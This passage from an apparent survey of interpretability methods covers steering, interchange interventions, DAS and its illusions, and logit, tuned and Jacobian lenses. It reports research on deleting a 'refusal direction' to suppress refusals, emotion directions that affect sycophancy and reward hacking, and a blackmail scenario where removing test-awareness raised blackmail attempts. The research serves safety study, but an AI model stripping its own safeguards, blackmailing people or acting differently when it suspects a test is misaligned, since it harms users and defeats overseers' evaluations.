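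In the same example, strong steering changes $a$ from its usual 1 or −1 to 6.88 or 4.88. This simple model ignores $a$, but the layers of a real model may respond to such values in ways they never do on ordinary text.

If deleting a feature has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Successfully steering the model by adding the feature is also weak evidence of use. A deletion is better evidence of use if it changes behaviour as predicted, and does so more than comparable deletions do.

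### The refusal direction

The best-known positive result concerns refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. They then chose among the resulting candidate directions using a separate validation set.

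"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the chosen direction on new instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and deleting the direction at every layer and token position greatly reduced refusals. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The two tests gave consistent results in models from five families, which is much stronger evidence that the models use the direction than either test would be alone.

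The result left open what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones the model would refuse, so the direction could have represented harmfulness or refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for the two. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *Minionese* also summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can control refusal.

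Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions that lack necessary details, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 perpendicular). Yet steering with any of them had nearly the same effect. On a test set where the unmodified model refused half the prompts, strong steering raised refusals to at least 92%, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. Such high rates leave little room for differences between directions, but refusals of both kinds of prompt also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ by direction. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human.

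Deletion distinguished the eleven directions much better than steering, which had made them all look like equally good candidates for "the" refusal direction. In Gemma, deleting any single direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a common pool of harmful prompts, whereas deleting a direction computed from all eleven kinds of refusal stopped 81%. In Qwen 7B, deleting a single direction stopped between 1% and 74% of refusals, and deleting the combined one stopped 87%. Each model therefore seems to have a component common to the different kinds of refusal, along with other components for particular kinds.

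### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues identified directions for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's preferences, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). These results concern how the model represents emotions and do not establish whether it feels any.

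Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026) tested directions of this kind in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their controls show how much an apparent effect can shrink. They computed directions for eight emotions from labelled texts and tested whether the models use them to judge tweets as positive or negative. Probes given only the eight emotion scores were right 89% and 91% of the time.

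To test steering, Khan and colleagues combined the emotion directions into one running from unpleasant to pleasant, and added or subtracted it at 5% of the activation's length. They measured the margin between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Steering moved this margin by 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger. These shifts were about twice the median for 50 random directions, but smaller than those from the strongest random direction, 0.19 and 0.59. After they removed the main pattern that also occurs in neutral text from the emotion directions, the shifts rose to 0.39 and 1.21, about twice those from the strongest random direction. The shift of 1.21 in the larger model multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.4.

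Deleting the seven-dimensional subspace spanned by the original emotion directions reduced accuracy in the two models by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, from about 87%. Deleting random seven-dimensional subspaces reduced it by less than one point. However, the emotion subspace contained 4.7% and 8.1% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.8% and 0.3% for the random ones, so deleting it was a much larger change. When Khan and colleagues shrank that change to match the size of the random deletions, it reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than they did. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

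The matched comparison probably understates how much the models depend on the subspace, because the smaller change removes only part of the emotion component. The average sizes imply that it removed about 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. However, between 41% and 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative texts lies inside the emotion subspace, so the models may just be using sentiment. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

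A direction can steer a behaviour reliably without explaining why the behaviour arose. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect the trust and cooperation of language models. Steering with emotion directions changed how much the models transferred to others, and stronger steering had a larger effect. But sensitivity to steering did not explain the original effect of training, and the study calls for more work on the mechanism.

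### Controls for a sound test

Random directions show how much behaviour changes when the model is disturbed in any way. They should match the intervention in size. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models with pleasant and unpleasant states, gives its random vectors the same length as the real one at each strength. Testing many random directions and comparing against the strongest as well as the average also helps. In Qwen, the emotion direction had a larger effect than the typical random direction, but not than the strongest. Even so, random directions are a fairly weak control, because activations vary mostly along a few directions that a random one largely misses. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that future work also use controls drawn from the data.

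A coherence check guards against mistaking general damage to the model for a specific effect. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense would count as not refusing. They therefore also used a separate model to judge whether the responses were harmful. When choosing the direction, they preferred candidates that changed the model's other behaviour little.

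Researchers often search over many layers, positions and strengths. The best of several hundred candidates will look good on the data used to select it, perhaps by luck, so researchers have to measure its effect on held-out inputs. Inputs they have looked at don't count as held out. Khan and colleagues had already inspected the tweets in their deletion experiment, so they call its results exploratory.

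Finally, researchers should write down what they expect before they intervene. *Social Priors* partly did this by fixing its combined emotion direction before testing a range of strengths, although earlier analyses had informed the choice. Researchers should also predict what will stay the same, as in Harding's example of grammatical number and tense, because almost any damage to a model lowers its accuracy.

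## Testing use by swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention sets a feature to the value it has on another input, whereas deletion and steering set it to a value the researcher chooses. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records the feature's value, then runs the model on a base input, replaces the feature's value with the recorded one, and runs the remaining layers. Many papers call this activation patching.

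To know what output to expect, the researcher needs a hypothesis about how the model uses the feature, stated as a small algorithm with named variables. Suppose a network takes four objects and judges whether (w = x) = (y = z). The correct answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. In the base input (A, A, B, C), only the left pair is equal, and in the source input (D, E, F, F), only the right pair is, so the correct answer to both is "false". But if the network follows the algorithm, copying the value of "the left pair is equal" from source to base should make it answer "true", because both pairs now count as unequal. If the swap only carried over the source's answer, the network would still answer "false".

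An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Swapping everything at one position

The simplest swap replaces the whole activation at one token position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares such swaps with linear probes in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The model has one token for each patch of the image, plus a classification token (CLS) that collects information for the answer. It counted the one to ten black shapes in each image with 100% accuracy.

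In one experiment, the source image showed objects A and B, and the base image showed only A. Huang and Chang replaced the activation at A's position in the base image with the one from the source image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A appears in both images. The reverse swap changed the answer from 2 to 1. Yet probes could decode the count only poorly from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens had no effect. Probes also exceeded 90% accuracy on the CLS token in the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

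Choosing tokens by probe accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong ones at almost every depth. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though in a single model with very simple pictures. The lack of effect in the last layers is less surprising given that a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the CLS token, and object tokens eventually have no layers left in which to influence it. The middle-layer swaps show that an object token carries something that affects counting, but not that it holds the count. When Huang and Chang moved the shared object's token from an image of four objects into an image of one, the answer rose only to 2. Because the swap replaces the whole activation, it cannot isolate which information in the token affects the answer.

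### Distributed alignment search

Isolating one variable requires swapping only part of the activation. Early work swapped groups of neurons, which fails if the network spreads a variable over several neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps directions instead. If $b$ and $s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the new activation is

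$$h' = b + R^\top (Rs - Rb),$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. $Rs$ and $Rb$ are the amounts of these directions in the two activations, so $h'$ has the source's values along them and the base's values everywhere else.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. With rounded weights, its two hidden neurons are

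$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1), which gives $b = (-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source (1, 1), which gives $s = (0.60, 1.28)$. If the network stores p and q separately, moving p from source to base should produce "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too low, so the answer stays "false". Now let $R$ have the single row (0.94, 0.34). Then $Rs = 1$ and $Rb = 0$, and

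$$h' = (-0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).$$

The sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true". The network does store p separately, but along a direction that lies between its neurons.

Swapping along $R$ gives the predicted answer in all 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping the first neuron gives it in 15, an interchange accuracy of 94%. But changing nothing would already score 75%, because replacing p with the source's value usually leaves "p and q" unchanged. Interchange accuracy should therefore be compared with a baseline, as probe accuracy should.

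In a real model, nobody knows $R$ in advance. DAS freezes the model's weights, uses the algorithm to label many pairs of inputs with the output expected after the swap, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the model produce those outputs as often as possible. The researcher chooses the number of rows in $R$ by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version for the language model Alpaca, Boundless DAS, which learns that number too. More recently, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to how models keep track of people's pronouns.

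Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the equality task described above. In its first layer, DAS found directions for the two equality variables with an interchange accuracy of 100%, while the best match that used individual neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. (These are scores on the training pairs, from the best of three runs.)

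Their second experiment shows why a perfect score does not guarantee that the label is right. They took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word implies the second", again with 100% accuracy. But they could also split that subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had stored the identities of the two words there, and a later step computed how they were related. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, which is good evidence that the network represents equality itself.

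DAS may fail to find a value that the model does compute. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carry digit in written addition in two versions of a language model. With the best swaps it found, the two versions gave the expected new answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. They may still compute a carry at another position, or in a form that this kind of swap does not capture.

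### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for any swap that produces the right output, and such a swap can work without using the feature the way the model does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose one layer's activation has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is +1 or −1 depending on the feature, but no later part of the model uses it. The second, $x_2$, affects the output with a weight of 1, but it is 0 on every input. This layer therefore contributes nothing to the output on ordinary inputs. Swapping $x_1$ alone has no effect, and neither does swapping $x_2$ alone, because it is 0 in both the source and the base.

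Now swap along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with source (1, 0) and base (−1, 0). The amounts of $v$ in the two activations are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The layer's contribution to the output rises from 0 to 1. The swap measured a difference in $x_1$, which the model does not use, and added half of it to $x_2$, which is normally zero. If the model processes the feature in another layer, a researcher who saw this result would locate it in the wrong place. Swapping the entire activation exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and the contribution stays at 0.

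Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task is to continue sentences like "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to". The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 hardly matters for this task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. The middle column below gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference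 between the two names' logits. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference (%) | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
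| Same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping the value along the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, although swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthens that preference. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the output also eliminates most of the effect, as in the two-coordinate example. The effect of the residual stream direction does not depend on such a part. That direction is also similar (cosine similarity 0.78) to the one that most affects where the name-copying heads attend.

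Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect anything later. If one component passes information to a later one through the residual stream, the hidden activation of an MLP between them will probably contain both a direction that varies with that information and a normally inactive direction that can have the same effect on the later component. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

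They also found misleading directions for facts, such as one that can be used to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They showed that swapping values along such directions is closely related to a popular method of editing facts by changing a model's weights. This may explain why these weight edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had observed.

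### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test that removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues had used a toy network that copies its input $x$ through the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, with output weights (0, 2, 1). The third coordinate carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a good direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory one. With an input of 1 and a source of 5, a swap along either direction changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues point out that the good direction also has a part that the output weights ignore. Removing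 it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector raises the output by only 0.8, a fifth of the original increase of 4, so the test seems to reject the good direction.

This holds only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the subspace spanned by the remaining part, which means rescaling the vector to length one. The output is then 5, the full effect. But the illusory direction also passes this version of the test, because its remaining part points the same way. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output number, so the toy network is poor evidence for either side. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. Their argument depends on treating real components, such as MLPs and attention heads, as meaningful units.

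Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS failed to find name position in the MLP, because GPT-2 does the task correctly more than 90% of the time and the swap flipped only 4.2% of answers. In their replication, DAS swaps flipped about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the logit measure can mislead, because if the model gave the correct name a probability of 50.5% and the other name 49.5%, a trivial shift in probability would halve the logit difference. That is true, but the average odds in this experiment were about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues respond to the low flip rate by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with this much influence would together change the answer.

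A more serious objection to the experiment on facts is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass that test, because the swap only has to carry over the source's answer, and a direction trained this way would probably fail on other facts. In the name experiment, they did test on new names, objects and sentence templates.

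Both groups agree that the MLP plays little part in tracking name position. Under Wu and colleagues' standard, claiming otherwise would have required an interchange accuracy near the model's own accuracy, so a researcher who followed it would not have been misled here. But the mechanism is real, and it can mislead someone who looks only for a significant effect. The best safeguard is to report the swap of the whole activation alongside the learned one. The MLP may contain two working subspaces whose effects cancel, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even then the network does not produce the effect by itself. An effect larger than that of the whole swap is a warning, not proof, since the well-supported residual-stream direction also had one (140.7% against 123.6%). *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) therefore reports whole swaps as a reference, not as an upper limit.

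### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS can find a variable only if the model stores it along straight directions. Causal abstraction does not require straight directions, so one could instead pass both activations through any invertible function $\varphi$, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back with $\varphi^{-1}$. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

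The reason resembles Pimentel and colleagues' argument about powerful probes. If an activation identifies its input, $\varphi$ can compute the value of any variable from scratch. If every answer has some activation that produces it, $\varphi^{-1}$ can return an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The function is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the match is no evidence of how the network computes.

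To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear functions on the Pythia language models, using the same kind of name task as above. Their algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Interchange accuracy was 100% on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. On the equality task, it exceeded 80% on small networks with random weights.

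The claim that a model implements an algorithm becomes testable again if we assume that models store variables in linear subspaces, because a linear map can fail to match the algorithm. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. Their most complex nonlinear function matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end. They find this suggestive but cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Geiger and colleagues also found that ordinary DAS can exceed chance on a random network if its hidden layer is far larger than its input, so a search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful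 control even for linear swaps.

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. If any mapping between physical states and program states counts, almost everything runs every program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss these "triviality arguments" in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and think the most productive way forward is through generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. Their nonlinear functions failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. But the functions did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test using only familiar names would not have revealed the problem. Passing the harder test, with new names, would still not rule out rival explanations. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere,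 All at Once* (2025) as showing that many algorithms can match the same network.

### New combinations of real values

A swap uses values from real inputs, but their combination can be new, so the resulting activation can still be off-distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that activations after Boundless DAS swaps in a language model differed measurably from natural ones.

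The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if they respond only to whether a number is positive, replacing 3 with 1 makes an unusual combination but cannot change the output. The difference is harmful if the new activation activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, as in the subspace illusion. Grant and colleagues add that the test itself may not reveal the damage. In one of their small networks, an intervention gives the expected answer but also makes the network more sensitive to a separate context signal. Tests with weak signals would miss this, but a signal just over 0.75 now changes the answer to a third category, which normally never happens below 1.

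Some studies now check how unusual their altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations altered by its interventions on the model Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, within the range of natural variation. Such a check can rule out large distortions, but not the subspace illusion. In the two-coordinate example, the altered activation (0, 1) is the same length as the natural ones, and *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a learned swap never changes an activation by more than the distance between source and base.

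Grant and colleagues propose training the swap to stay close to natural activations. Their method averages natural activations that have the combination of values the swap should produce, and penalises swapped activations that are far from that average. In the language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In simulated data, directions learned with the penalty also worked better on categories outside the training set. They stress that smaller divergence reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it. They recommend that researchers report the divergence and repeat their swaps in different contexts.

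## Reading activations as words from the vocabulary

A vocabulary lens takes the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which the model uses to score tokens after its last layer, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. This gives a ranked list of words for each layer and token position. Researchers don't have to label features in advance, as they do for a probe, or form a hypothesis about which value to exchange, as they do for a swap.

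### Three lenses

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens skips the remaining layers. The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens works well near the end of the network, where the remaining layers add little.

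The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. An early layer stores "Mars" in the first, but only the second determines the final score for "Mars". For the activation (3, 0), the logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0. A later layer then adds the first number to the second, so the activation becomes (3, 3) and "Mars" scores 3. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) says the lens fails in early layers because the model has not yet rotated its representations into the coordinates of the output.

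Belrose and colleagues (2023) corrected for such changes with the tuned lens. It applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ at each layer,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)),$$

and training adjusts both to match the model's final output. But this rewards any information that predicts the output, including information the model doesn't use. Suppose the two-number model from earlier holds its truth value $a$ at one token position, while the familiarity value $b$ is still at another and will arrive later through attention. A tuned lens at the first position will learn to report "yes" whenever $a$ is positive. It will be right 95% of the time, although changing $a$ would change none of the answers.

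The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures effects instead of fitting predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which records how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in $h_\ell$ changes slightly. The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

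$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;u \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,u}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The average covers 1,000 sequences $p$ of 128 tokens, the positions $t$ at which the activation could change, and every position $u$ from there to the end of the text. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) In the "Mars" example,

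$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix},$$

so the lens finds "Mars" before the later layer has moved it. It would also ignore $a$ in the two-number model, where the derivative of the answer with respect to $a$ is zero. One assumption remains. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, as if the remaining layers responded linearly.

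Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a question where the model must identify Mars to answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" before showing "Mars" and "red" in later layers, and the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens recovered the intermediate concepts best on all six sets, though it only modestly beat the logit lens on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, which is acceptable for a tool meant to show intermediate steps.

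The tuned lens's failure in early layers is particularly clear. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

The derivative on a single prompt combines a general tendency to say a word with the word's particular use on that prompt. Averaging over prompts isolates the general tendency, so the J-lens can list words that the model is not about to say. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction to Claude's activations while it read a question about whether someone had implanted a thought. Claude said "lightning" only when it named the thought in its reply.

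However, the average may not describe any actual prompt. Suppose the later layer in the "Mars" example copies the first number to the second in only a fifth of contexts. The average derivative is then 0.2, and the lens gives "Mars" a score of 0.6 on every prompt with that activation, including those where the layer copies nothing. If the layer instead adds the number in half of contexts and subtracts it in the other half, the average is zero, so the lens shows nothing even though the model uses the number every time.

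Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where $a$ is the average size of the response to a change along $v$. The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the responses at different later positions agree, and $\rho_c$ does the same for different contexts. Both run from 0, when the responses cancel, to 1. The lens therefore favours slowly changing information such as the topic of a document over information that changes with every word. It also favours concepts whose effects do not depend on context, which a rule such as "today is opposite day" would upset. On four open models, J-lens directions were consistently more coherent in this sense than random ones.

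A J-lens can be a poor approximation of the remaining layers as a whole and still preserve particular concepts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the lens to the open model Qwen3.6-27B, 39 layers before the lens's target. The lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, yet the lens preserved "Italy" on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

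Yan and colleagues suggest interpreting the average as the slope of the best linear regression of the final activation on $h_\ell$, which it would equal if activations were Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with extreme outliers. The identity also assumes that the final activation is a function of $h_\ell$ alone. When another position holds correlated information, a regression attributes that information's effect to $h_\ell$, whereas a derivative does not. The regression view therefore leaves out the main advantage of the J-lens over the tuned lens.

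Averaging over fewer position pairs may help. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives, so they rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20%. An intermediate concept then appeared among the top ten words in an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7, although there was no increase on multi-step factual questions.

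### The J-space

Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more words than dimensions, so these vectors can span the entire residual stream, and any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with positive weights, and call the set of these sums the J-space. An activation's J-space component is the sum in this set closest to it, which they approximate with a greedy search.

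They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because in the middle layers about 25 vectors typically improve the reconstruction more than random directions do. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a larger $k$ would make the J-space larger. With $k$ set to the typical number of such vectors at each layer, the J-space explains at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explain.

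We can infer little about whether the model uses a component from its small share of the variance, as the two-number model showed. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as evidence that many parts of the model read them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the lens selects directions that have large downstream effects. Interventions on particular concepts are more informative.

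### Swapping one word for another

To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, compute the two amounts $c = V^\dagger h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse), and set

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two amounts. If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", $h'$ contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap takes both values from the same activation, not from a second input.

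On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the correct answer for the replacement the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would bypass the second step of reasoning. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first finds the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

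They also tested whether different computations read the same vector. Exchanging "France" and "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the activation. Swaps of number words had the lowest success rate, either because Claude computes with small numbers outside the J-space or because it represents them along directions other than those the lens found.

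Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions found without the lens. For each of 90 two-step questions, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the resulting direction into its J-space component and the remainder.

| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
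|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | – | 60% |
| J-space component | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original value | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder affects the answer mostly because later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space. This is good evidence that Claude's two-step reasoning depends on the J-space component, and that most of what a probe would find for the same concept has little direct effect on the answer.

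A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight prose passages, and "Spanish" or the name of another language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever task they gave the model. Swapping "Spanish" and "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the continuation may have relied on how the language was represented in the passage.

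In a second experiment, Claude had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of their length. Numbers almost never appeared in the J-lens during this task, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties at every position did not change where the lines broke. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer, for instance from 46 to 65. Claude evidently keeps a count for breaking lines that the J-lens does not show.

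### Deleting words

Deletion can test a group of related concepts together. In a scenario designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors of about 30 such tokens throughout the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, though in most runs after the deletion it still refused on ethical grounds.

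To suppress the J-space as a whole, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They did not delete the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid removing the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

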